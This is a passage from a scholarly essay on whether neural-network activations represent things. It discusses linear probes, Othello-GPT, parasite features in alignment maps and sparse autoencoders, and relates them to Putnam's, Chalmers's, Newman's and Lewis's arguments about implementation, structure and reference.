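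The onion code satisfies only half of the linear hypothesis. We can change a symbol by addition, just as we can change the second digit of 0.352 from 5 to 7 by adding 0.02, whatever the other digits are. But we can't read a symbol linearly, because the projection onto any direction mixes several positions. Whether the code counts as linear therefore depends on whether we require linear writing or linear reading. Csordás and colleagues require a separate subspace for each symbol, and by that standard the smallest networks have no linear representation of individual symbols.

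Somebody could reply that the final state doesn't represent the second symbol, and that the network represents it only after removing the first. This is less convincing than the similar reply we considered about subject-verb disagreement. In that example, a later layer had to compute a property for the first time, whereas here the network stores a symbol it has already received and later reproduces it. If this does not count as representing the symbol, the linear criterion excludes ordinary memory whenever a network is short of space.

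These networks are small and the task is artificial, so the result is little evidence of how often large language models use such codes. But it refutes the strong hypothesis as a universal claim about trained networks. Considering the evidence as a whole, Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Black or mine

Sometimes a code looks non-linear because the researcher has tested for the wrong content. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. Li and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than a fifth of the squares, while probes with a hidden layer had the 1.7% error rate mentioned earlier. A linear criterion therefore seemed to miss this representation.

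Later that year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and trained linear probes on these labels. The probes could read the board almost perfectly, and the researchers could change which moves the model predicted as legal by editing activations along the directions they had found.

We can see why with two numbers. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when $mt = 1$:

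| | Black to move ($t = 1$) | White to move ($t = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Disc is "mine" ($m = 1$) | black | white |
| Disc is "yours" ($m = -1$) | white | black |

This is an exclusive-or. If the activation encodes $m$ and $t$ linearly and the data include both players' turns, a linear probe for "mine" succeeds but one for "black" fails. If the data included only positions with black to move, the two labels would be identical and both probes would succeed.

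So a linear criterion can help choose between contents. The activations determine both the colour and the owner of every disc, and the information definition gives no reason to prefer either. The linear criterion favours ownership, which also makes sense for a model that has to find legal moves for the next player.

But this also makes negative results hard to interpret. When a linear probe fails, the network may use a non-linear code, or it may use a linear code for a property nobody has thought of. Defenders of the strong hypothesis can always hope for a better description, and if any description is allowed, they are certain to find one, because every direction linearly encodes at least the value of its own projection. In the onion network, that value would be a weighted mixture of all the symbols. The hypothesis is only interesting if we restrict the contents to properties we have an independent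 reason to care about.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

A linear criterion can also admit too much, because activation spaces have so many dimensions. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the ways a linear rule can divide a set of points into two labelled groups. Suppose we have $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which means that no $d$ of them lie on one flat surface through the origin. Let $C(N, d)$ be the number of labellings for which such a surface can separate the two groups.

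Now add one more point. Every separable labelling of the old points can be extended to the new one in at least one way. It can be extended in both ways exactly when a suitable boundary can pass through the new point, because we can then tilt the boundary slightly to put the point on either side. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N, d-1)$ labellings of this kind. This gives

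$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)$$

A single point has two possible labels, so $C(1, d) = 2$. Working upwards from there,

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

If $N$ is at most $d$, the sum includes every term and equals $2^{N-1}$, so a linear rule can reproduce all $2^N$ labellings. If $N$ is $2d$, the sum includes half the terms and equals $2^{N-2}$, so a linear rule can reproduce half of the labellings.

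An adjustable threshold gives a probe one extra dimension, so we set $d$ to 3 instead of 2 for the four inputs of the exclusive-or example. The formula then gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are exclusive-or and its reverse.

In high dimensions, the proportion of separable labellings falls abruptly from almost all to almost none as the number of points grows. For $N$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, it equals the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. In 100 dimensions, it is over 99.99% for 150 points, 50% for 200 and less than 0.1% for 250. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so if a researcher collects 4,000 sentences whose activations are in general position, some direction will separate them perfectly under any labelling, even a random one.

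The usual remedy is to test the probe on new sentences. A direction fitted to random labels will then do no better than chance, so the counting result is no objection to a linear probe that generalises. However, this remedy doesn't work for small, closed sets of concepts. For example, there are 128 ways to divide the seven days of the week into two labelled groups. If the days' average activations are in general position in a wide layer, a linear rule can reproduce any of these divisions, including one that separates Tuesday and Thursday from the other days because their names begin with "T".

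Testing the probe on new sentences would not show that this rule is accidental. Gupta and colleagues found that activations cluster by day in natural text, and if the clusters are tight enough, a boundary fitted to some sentences will also work on others. Restricting the probe to the plane of the weekday circle would rule out the "T" rule. With $d$ = 3, for two coordinates and a threshold, the formula gives 44 of the 128 labellings, namely those in which each group is an unbroken run of days. The "T" rule is not among them, because Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday. But this result depends on choosing the plane, and we need a reason to look there and not at the whole layer.

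### Joining a direction that varies to one that acts

A researcher could also require that the network use the direction, so that editing the "T" direction changes the output in the right way. DAS requires both linearity and causal use when its map is a rotation. This excludes many accidental directions, but it still allows some combinations that the network itself never makes.

Makelov and colleagues described one kind in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). Suppose that one coordinate of an activation varies with the input but has no effect on later layers, and that a second coordinate affects later layers but is 0 for every real input. Let the base activation be (−1, 0) and the source activation be (1, 0). If we replace the base's component along the direction (1, 1) with the source's, the edited activation is (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output may change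 as if the network had been using the first coordinate. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that a direction can include an inert part and still be a real representation. As *Parasite Features* summarises the exchange, they argued that a representation in an early layer need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, and later layers read only the second. Activations then vary along the diagonal, although its first coordinate is inert. A rule that excluded inert parts would reject this representation for no good reason.

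In the second case, the active coordinate already varies with the property without any intervention, so editing the diagonal produces states like those of real inputs. In the first case, the active coordinate changes only when the researcher intervenes. We can therefore defend Wu and colleagues' general point and still reject the first direction, but this reasoning doesn't depend on linearity.

### Parasite features

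In the previous section's example, a rotation joined an inert neuron that recorded the subject's gender to a direction that controls the verb's number. *Parasite Features* extends the problem to coordinates that are both active in ordinary use. Its general definition replaces the neuron with any discriminative direction, along which a gap separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. It replaces the verb direction with any steering direction, along which a large enough movement determines some aspect of the output. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, although the two directions are causally independent in the network.

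Linear maps are especially good at this. When a researcher applies an invertible linear map and swaps one coordinate, the edited activation is

$$h' = h_b + \langle r,\, h_s - h_b\rangle\, w$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The edit measures the difference between source and base along the direction $r$, then adds a corresponding amount of the direction $w$. In a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are always the same. In other linear maps they can differ, as long as $\langle r, w\rangle = 1$, so a map can read one direction and write to another.

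This matters most when the signal that distinguishes the inputs is weak. In the earlier example, −1 on the number direction means singular and 1 means plural. Suppose the gender neuron is only −0.1 for masculine and 0.1 for feminine, and both subjects are singular, with a masculine base and a feminine source. No rotation can raise the number value above −0.9, so the verb stays singular. But a linear map can add ten times the change in the gender value to the number value. The gender value changes by 0.2, so the new number value is −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1, and the verb becomes plural.

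The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and are not parallel, and the gap between the two classes of input is large enough compared with the variation within each class. A second proof covers rotations, which need stricter conditions because they cannot amplify a weak signal. Unlike the theorem about arbitrary maps, these proofs do not rely on anything like a look-up table.

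### Parasites in language models

The experimenters looked for parasite features with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, then applies a linear map to two of its coordinates. The first task used a deliberately absurd rule, under which singular masculine subjects take a singular verb and singular feminine subjects take a plural one. No competent speaker of English follows this rule, and a good language model should not either.

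They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new ones. The score was the change in the log odds of the verb form that the rule requires, so a score of 2 multiplies its odds by about 7. In Qwen2-1.5b, the flexible maps scored 2.83 at their best layer and rotations scored 2.03. In GPT2-Medium, rotations did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. A flexible map trained on genuine agreement in number scored 4.3 at its best layer. Maps trained on the false rule therefore had a smaller effect than the one trained on the true rule, but the effect was still substantial, even with rotations.

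The second task was harder to dismiss. When we add 27 and 64, the units sum to 11, so we carry 1 to the tens. Other researchers had proposed this carry as a variable that a language model might really use, and included it in a benchmark for interpretability methods. If a model does use it, replacing the carry with the 0 carried in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The flexible maps found such a variable in Llama3.1-8b, which solves over 99% of these problems, although rotations had failed to find one.

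Three further tests suggest that it was a parasite:

1. The experimenters moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In genuine number agreement, the two directions were not at right angles, and the prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.
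2. They trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by $n$ instead of 10, for every $n$ from 1 to 9. All of these worked at least 96.6% of the time. Nobody would propose that carrying a 1 changes an answer by 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry.
3. They removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model hardly needs the plane to add, although it may be able to compensate for what is missing.

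Llama3.1-8b might still encode a carry variable non-linearly, or in a place that the maps did not find. The experiments show that a map close to a rotation can pass a test of causal use on new inputs without finding a variable that the model uses.

The definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, but the paper doesn't define that phrase formally. It says two directions are causally independent if they concern unrelated properties, such as gender and number, or if moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary set by the steering direction. The first condition doesn't apply to the carry, because a carry affects the tens digit. So we need some idea of which internal connections the network uses before we can decide whether a feature is a parasite, and we can't get that from a high score under a linear map.

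### Whether sparsity helps

Another way to reduce the number of admissible directions is to accept only those that belong to a sparse description of the activations. Many researchers think that networks encode more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition, with only a few features active on any input. A sparse autoencoder looks for these features. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary $D$ of directions and describes each activation $h$ as a combination $Dz$ of a few of them, where $z$ lists how strongly each one is present. As Barez and colleagues explain, the standard version minimises the average of

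$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$, and it favours descriptions that use few directions. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so a researcher cannot direct it to find a coin-toss labelling. This makes being in the dictionary a stricter criterion than linear separability.

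However, the result depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose that a network encodes three colours and three shapes in six perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for a red square is the sum of the red and square directions. A dictionary with these six entries reconstructs the activation exactly, with two coefficients of 1 and a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours one entry for "red square" over separate entries for "red" and "square", even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

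A related problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general entry, such as "dog", with several specific ones, such as entries for different breeds. Barez and colleagues list it among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with the fact that training with different random seeds can produce different dictionaries. If a network represented whatever had an entry in the dictionary, then what it represented could change with the dictionary's size or the random seed, even though the network stayed the same.

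The seven days of the week are a less clear case. A dictionary might give each day its own entry, which would lose the circular order but fit the evidence that the days are separate states. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to help find the circles, so these tools can help find multidimensional features even though their basic units are single directions. Used this way, they supply candidates, and other tests are needed to choose between them.

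Requiring sparsity also fails to exclude untrained networks. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and an automated procedure rated the resulting dictionary entries about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This is probably because text is sparse, in that most words appear in few sentences, and random weights largely preserve this pattern. A dictionary entry that responds to one word or topic may therefore describe the text rather than anything the model learned.

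We could again add a causal test and keep only the entries that change the output in a sensible way when edited. But *Parasite Features* points out that an autoencoder might merge a discriminative direction and a steering direction into one entry, because its objective rewards compact descriptions of activations. Such an entry would pass both tests by responding to one property and controlling another, even though the network never connects the two.

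## Earlier triviality arguments about computation, structure and language

Philosophers faced the same problem long before researchers trained alignment maps. In *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, Isaac (2019) treats Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell and two arguments by Hilary Putnam, from 1980 and 1988, as versions of one worry. In each case, a theory requires some correspondence between two things, such as a program and a machine, and a critic shows that such a correspondence nearly always exists. Defenders of these theories then had to explain which correspondences count, and their answers are also candidate restrictions on alignment maps.

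### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. If he is right, and having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton, then a rock has a mind.

Consider a rock during three successive minutes. Let $s_1$ be the set of exact physical states that the rock goes through in the first minute, and define $s_2$ and $s_3$ in the same way for the next two. Putnam assumes that outside influences such as radiation keep an ordinary object from ever returning to exactly the same state, so the three sets do not overlap. We can now match the rock to different automata by grouping the sets differently:

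| Automaton | Rule | States over three minutes | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A light that blinks | A → B, B → A | A, B, A | A is $s_1$ or $s_3$; B is $s_2$ |
| A switch that stays on | A → B, B → B | A, B, B | A is $s_1$; B is $s_2$ or $s_3$ |

Under each grouping, the rock moves from state to state as the rule requires. The same method works for longer periods and for any other automaton without inputs.

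John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he suggested that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules had the same structure as the program. He inferred that computation depends on how an observer describes an object and is not an intrinsic physical property of that object.

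Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock does not produce the right outputs for given inputs. He argued that any system that does produce the right outputs implements every automaton that would give the same outputs for those inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved something very close to this about neural networks.

### Chalmers's demands

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the automaton. In slightly different surroundings, the rock might have passed from $s_1$ into a state that belongs to none of the groups. The automaton may also have rules that this run never uses, such as "C → D", and Putnam's grouping assigns no physical states to C or D. Chalmers therefore required an implementation to support counterfactuals. For the rule "C → D", this means that if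 the system were in a state that counts as C, however it had reached that state, it would move to one that counts as D.

He then showed that this requirement alone excludes very little. Suppose a system contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where it is set. The system then implements every automaton without inputs. To map an automaton onto it, we label the clock's successive states with the automaton's successive states. If some of the automaton's states have not come up, we start again from one of them with the dial in a new position.

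Inputs make this harder, because the same state must now lead to different next states depending on the input. But Chalmers found that the result still holds if the system has an "input memory", a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can label each of these states with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs, and every counterfactual about the automaton's states is then true. His example is a machine that outputs 0 whatever number it receives. If we add a dial and an input memory, the machine also implements an automaton that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

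The injective layers of a neural network are input memories in this sense, since they give every input a different activation. So it makes sense that the theorem assumes injectivity.

Chalmers's remedy was to require states to have parts. The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list $[S^1, \dots, S^n]$, and each part has its own rule that determines its next value from the previous list and the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each part, and the regions must change as the rules require for every combination of values.

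Giving each region its own input memory is not enough to satisfy this requirement. Suppose there are three regions, and each adds the latest input to its own record. The correct next value of $S^1$ will usually depend on $S^2$ and $S^3$ too. But the first region's record contains nothing about the other two regions, so its next state will be the same whatever values we give them.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, responds to Chalmers by defending a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through in a single run. This may matter for theories of consciousness, which have to explain why events that never happen should affect what somebody experiences now. It matters less for claims that a network represents syntax or board positions, because those claims are about how the network responds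 to many inputs.

### Which demands the theorem's networks meet

As Geiger and colleagues note, philosophers had generally presumed that causal and counterfactual demands would prevent triviality results like the theorem. We can compare the theorem with Chalmers's demands one at a time:

| Chalmers's demand | Do the theorem's networks meet it? |
|---|---|
| Each state leads reliably to the next | Yes. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before. |
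| The system would also respond correctly to inputs it did not receive | Yes. The match holds for every possible input. |
| Inputs and outputs do not correspond to the automaton's in an arbitrary way | Yes. The inputs are the same as the algorithm's, and the output is the answer that the network ranks highest. |
| States that do not occur on a given run also have physical counterparts | Only for values that some input would produce, directly or through another such intervention. |
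| The parts of a state give the right result in every combination | Yes, for combinations of those values, but only after the alignment map has re-described the activations. |
| Each part has its own physical region | No. One coordinate of the re-described activation can depend on every unit in the layer. |

The last demand is the important one, because the proof's map does not meet it. In the two-bit network, the map turned the activation (0, 1) into the point (2, 2). Both units affect both the coordinate assigned to $Z$ and the spare coordinate, so neither coordinate has a region of the network to itself. Chalmers had explained that if an arbitrary function of the whole system can determine the value of each part, the conditions for implementing an automaton with parts become the same as those for implementing one without them.

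We could enforce the demand by allowing only the identity map, so that each variable needs its own units. However, this would exclude the network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from two units that each mix the inputs, although a simple rotation separates the inputs. Chalmers himself suspected that the demand was too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can store the same item in different places at different times. He thought a weaker kind of independence might be enough, but left open how far we could relax the condition without readmitting the false implementations.

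Chalmers also found a system that should fail his test but passes it. If every region records the previous contents of all the regions, each region has enough information to determine its next value in every combination. This example did not worry him much because the system would have to be enormous. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. Still, he wanted to exclude such systems in principle. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out the details.

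The map for the two-bit network uses the same trick, since each coordinate of the point $(k, k)$ records the entire input. It avoids the explosion in size because the proof treats activations as real numbers, and one real number can store any amount of information in its digits. Numbers in a computer have limited precision, so recording a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take nearly 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, and a layer of 4,096 such numbers could hold only four full copies. The problem still arises in practice, because the reversible networks that matched an algorithm to random language models ran on ordinary computers. We therefore cannot dismiss these cases the way Chalmers dismissed his astronomically large system.

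Even when each part of an automaton has its own region, the rule for updating a part can be any function. Brown objects in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that these automata can therefore perform any computation in a single step. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton and denies only that they implement every automaton.

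### Newman on structure

Russell claimed in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions but nothing else about it. Newman's reply, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), begins by defining what it means for two systems to share a structure. Let $S$ be a relation on a set $A$, and $R$ a relation on a set $B$. The systems have the same structure if we can pair off the members of $A$ and $B$ so that $S$ holds between two members of $A$ exactly when $R$ holds between their partners. Newman's example is a map of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other.

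If nothing is known about $R$ except that it exists, Russell's claim amounts to "there is some relation on the world with structure $W$". This is true of any collection with the right number of members. Take any pairing $f$ from $A$ to $B$ and define

$$R = \{(f(x), f(y)) : S(x, y)\}$$

By construction, $R$ has the same structure as $S$. For example, if four people sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbours, any four teaspoons have the same structure, even in a heap, because we can list four pairs of teaspoons that form a ring.

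Newman considered and rejected the reply that a list of pairs is not a real relation. Suppose there are four objects named $a$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and we want a relation that links the first to each of the others but does not link the others to one another. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is more than a list of pairs. It is unimportant, but Russell could not exclude it for that reason, because he would have to compare the importance of relations about which he knew nothing except which objects they connected.

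Newman's objection applies directly to theories that define representation as shared structure. The language models in the previous section arranged the days of the week in a circle. On such a theory, this arrangement represents the week because both are cyclical. But if the theory requires only that *some* relation among the seven activations has the structure of the week, any seven different activations meet the requirement, including those of an untrained network. The same activations would also represent the seven colours of the rainbow, in any order.

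The claim becomes informative if we specify the relation beforehand, for example as the order of the points around the circle. If we ignore direction and starting point, seven days can go round a circle in 360 different orders, and only one matches the calendar. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell along similar lines. On the first, we know only how many objects there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between the objects but not which objects they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial.

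However, the choice of plane can bring the triviality back. If the seven average activations are in general position in a layer with thousands of dimensions, each of the 360 orders appears in some plane. A researcher who searches for a plane in which the days follow the calendar is therefore certain to find one. The finding is evidence about the model only if the researcher chose the plane for another reason, such as that the activations vary most in it, or if the model itself uses the order.

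Isaac's defence of structural theories rests on the same point. Nobody would accept that whole numbers and fractions have the same order just because we can invent a new order for the fractions. To claim that two things share a structure is to claim that they already have it. Isaac adds that representation depends on a reason to expect the correspondence, such as a mechanism that produces it, and not just on the correspondence itself. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that a physical pathway connected those cells to the scene in front of the animal, but not which elements of the scene the cells responded to. Spots of light had no effect, but a cell fired when a slide went too far into the projector and its edge moved across the screen. They could discover this because the pathway, not their own choice of mapping,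 determined which elements corresponded to which cells.

In a neural network, the layers from the input to a given state are a mechanism of this kind, and we know it completely. But this mechanism maps every input property into the activations at once, so we still need a reason to pick one. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* proposes that the system must use the shared structure, in which case the later layers would also matter.

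### Putnam on reference

Putnam made a similar argument about words in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose that the world contains only two people, Ann and Bob, and that Ann is tall and Bob is short. We can swap what the names refer to and change the meaning of "is tall" to compensate:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" refers to | Ann | Bob |
| "Bob" refers to | Bob | Ann |
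| "is tall" applies to a person if | that person is tall | the other person is tall |
| "Ann is tall" | true | true |
| "Bob is tall" | false | false |

The two interpretations would still agree if Bob were tall and Ann were short, or if both were tall, so every sentence is true in the same circumstances under both. The argument works for any number of objects and any way of rearranging them, as long as we adjust every predicate and relation to match. So even if we knew which sentences were true in each possible situation, we couldn't work out from that what the individual words refer to.

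Othello-GPT is a natural example. Rotating an Othello board by 180° leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged, so it maps every legal game to another legal game. The rotation takes F5 to C4. Suppose we reinterpret the token "F5" as referring to C4, reinterpret the other tokens in the same way, and reassign the contents of the model's internal states to match. The model still gets everything right that it got right under the usual interpretation. It learned only from lists of moves, which don't favour either interpretation.

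The swapped interpretation still limits what the states can represent. It treats them as representing discs on a board, and a direction that tracks one square cannot represent the square next to it while everything else stays the same. The argument shows that relations among a model's states can determine the overall pattern of contents without determining which object each state is about.

### Compositional meanings for any language

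A language is compositional if the meaning of each complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. For example, if "big" and "large" mean the same, then "big sister" and "large sister" should too. But "big sister" means an older sister and "large sister" does not, so with these meanings the language is not compositional.

We can make it so without losing any of the original meanings. Let $m(e)$ be the meaning of an expression $e$, and define a new meaning

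$$\mu(e) = (m(e),\, e)$$

which pairs the old meaning with the expression itself. Now no two expressions have the same meaning. The meanings of the parts therefore identify the parts, and a table can supply the right meaning for each combination. "Big" and "large" no longer mean the same, so they can contribute differently to a phrase. To recover the original meaning, we just ignore the second half of the pair.

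Wlodek Zadrozny proved a more sophisticated version in 1994, in which the meaning of a whole always comes from applying the meaning of one part to the meaning of the other. Theo Janssen (1983) and Johan van Benthem (1986) had already made related arguments, which Geiger and colleagues compare with the theorem about alignment maps. Admittedly, $\mu$ is not what anyone meant by "meaning", and the original assignment is still not compositional. But these objections help only if we can tell which meanings are the right ones before we ask whether they are compositional.

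In a neural network, the activations serve as $\mu$. If a model gives every expression a different activation, the activations for "big" and "sister" together identify the phrase "big sister", so some function must map them to the activation for the phrase. The claim that the model represents phrases compositionally is then almost trivial. It could be false if we also required the function to be simple, such as a weighted sum, or to work for combinations that we did not use to find it.

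### Natural properties as a remedy

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that only a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property, such as electric charge, resemble each other in a way that things sharing the property of being either a teaspoon or a Tuesday do not. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he used this distinction to answer Putnam's argument about reference. He held that a correct interpretation has to make sense of what people say and should also assign their words natural properties where it can. By this standard, "is tall" is a better candidate for what a word means than "is such that the other person is tall".

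The same idea would answer Newman. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) defines a version of representation on which a model represents the world if it does so relative to some *natural* relations, and says that Newman's objection does not apply to this version, at least at first sight. Chalmers was less hopeful about computation. He saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural physical states that would serve this purpose, and thought one was needed for it to be an objective matter whether something has a mind.

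For a neural network, naturalness could restrict contents, vehicles or both. Restricting contents would allow "plural" and exclude some absurd alternatives, such as "plural or mentioned on a Tuesday", but it would not help with vehicles. Lewis's standard is also hard to apply here. He ranked properties by how simply we can define them in terms of the basic properties of physics. Grammatical number and the colour of an Othello disc are both very remote from those basic properties, and it is unclear why one direction in a layer should be more natural than another.

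Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) looked for a restriction on which physical states we may group together as one computational state. One version would require the grouped states to be physically similar. Putnam's grouping of $s_1$ with $s_3$ could fail this test, since we grouped them only to produce the sequence we wanted.

We can try this on the trained equality network, whose third layer moves inputs with the same equalities very close together. If we group activations by similarity, we get the equalities and not the identity of the first object, which seems right. But distance is not a reliable guide to similarity in general. If we multiply a unit's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same outputs, but the distances between its activations change. A similarity test would also exclude the onion code from the previous section, because in the decimal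 version 0.352 and 0.951 have the same second digit but are far apart.

It might be better to measure naturalness by how easily the network's own operations can use a distinction, which is the main argument for linear maps. The rest of the theory is exact, since Sutter and colleagues define a form of causal abstraction for any chosen family of alignment maps. Choosing a family therefore makes naturalness precise, but the definition does not determine which family to choose.

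### Causal links as a remedy

An obvious reply to the swapped interpretation is that "Ann" refers to Ann because Ann, not Bob, is causally connected to people's use of the name. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret "causally connected" along with the theory's other terms. Lewis thought this missed the point, because the proposal is that reference must follow the actual causal connections, not that some sentence about them must come out true.

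Newman also concluded that a causal relation was needed. He thought Russell could say something important about the unperceived world only if we know directly what it means for two events to be causally adjacent. But *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every version of the causal theory, so causal links alone would not answer it, even for perception.

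Causal abstraction is an exact version of this remedy for neural networks, because it requires internal states to have the right causes and effects. But the theorem shows that this requirement excludes almost nothing if we allow every invertible map.

The reason is that each re-description comes with its own causal links. Geiger and colleagues explain that an invertible map turns a causal model into another causal model, with new variables and mechanisms. We can read from the weights exactly which units affect which others, but not whether we should be looking at units, at rotated coordinates or at something more complicated. For example, the inert gender neuron has no link to the verb until a rotation mixes it with grammatical number.

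Philosophers of science have had a parallel dispute about structure. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi tried to answer Newman without restricting which relations count. They added operators such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the theory. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this solution effectively needs the restriction they rejected. Chalmers's counterfactuals have a similar limitation, because they exclude false implementations only if we also restrict what counts as a part of the system.

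### The use of signs by a community

Some signs have no natural connection to their meaning. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis discusses a code for telling Paul Revere how the British army was coming, in which one lantern in the church tower meant "by land" and two meant "by sea". The reverse code would have worked just as well. One lantern meant "by land" only because the man in the tower and the man watching both followed the same code and expected each other to follow it.

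Lewis made this precise with signalling games, which have a set of situations, a set of signals and a set of actions. The sender sees the situation and picks a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and picks an action. Their two rules form a signalling system if together they always produce the right action for the situation. With two situations, two signals and two actions, there are two signalling systems, one for each way of matching signals to situations. A signalling system is a convention only if the people in the group also have a reason to follow it as long as the others do, and expect one another to follow it.

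Conventions settle what the words that go into and come out of a language model refer to, which answers Putnam's argument for those words. "F5" refers to the square F5 and not C4 because Othello players use it that way, even though a model trained only on lists of moves could not distinguish the two squares. Conventions also explain what a probe's label means. When a dashboard displays a user's estimated age, researchers have agreed what the number stands for. But neither convention covers the activations between the model's input and output, because nobody uses those to communicate, and calling a direction "age" does not make the network use it as a sign of age.

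We could instead treat the network's own layers as senders and receivers. In the small network that chooses between "is" and "are", the first step sets A and B to (1, 1) for plural subjects, and the output unit responds with "are". The code is arbitrary in the same way as the lantern code, because training could have produced the opposite one, with (0, 0) for plural, as long as the output unit had changed to match. An idle unit such as C is not a signal on this account, because nothing responds to it.

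Layers have no expectations or reasons, so they cannot have a convention in Lewis's full sense, but the formal part of his theory requires neither. Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that simple trial-and-error learning can produce signalling systems without any agreement or understanding. To apply the model to a network, we would have to divide the network into senders and receivers and say which differences in an activation count as different signals. If any invertible map may define the signals, the theorem's constructions are allowed again. We would also need to say which action is right in each situation, because a signalling system is defined by success. That standard has to come from outside the activations, for instance from the task the network was trained on.

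## Function and error in philosophical theories of representation

A standard of success also makes failure possible. If the man in the tower hangs one lantern when the army is coming by sea, the lantern still means "by land", so the signal is false. Many philosophers think that something is a representation only if it can be wrong in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this with a kind of meaning that can't be false. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she has it, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she does. Thoughts are like the sentence, because people can have false beliefs.

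If a state could never be wrong, its content would be whatever caused it, and "represents" would mean only "responds to". Geiger, Harding and Icard take their third condition, that a state can misrepresent, from this tradition.

Grammatical number is a good test case. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that is given "I ate these" and should then assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". A researcher changes the activation for "these" from plural to singular and checks whether "apple" becomes more likely. Suppose that a direction in some model's activation space passes this test and also controls verb number. After "The keys", the activation along this direction has its plural value, and the model predicts "are". After "The key to the cabinets", it has the plural value again, and the model wrongly predicts "are", a mistake that people also make. We need a theory of content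 to justify the natural description of this mistake, which is that the model has misrepresented the subject as plural.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Dretske's 1981 book defined information so strictly that it cannot be false. A signal carries the information that something is the case only if the signal makes it certain, with a probability of 1 (Dretske 1983, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*). One reason is that information should survive copying. Suppose we accepted any probability above 0.9. If C makes B 91% likely, and B makes A 91% likely, C may make A only about 83% likely. Each step would meet the threshold, but C would not carry the information that A is the case.

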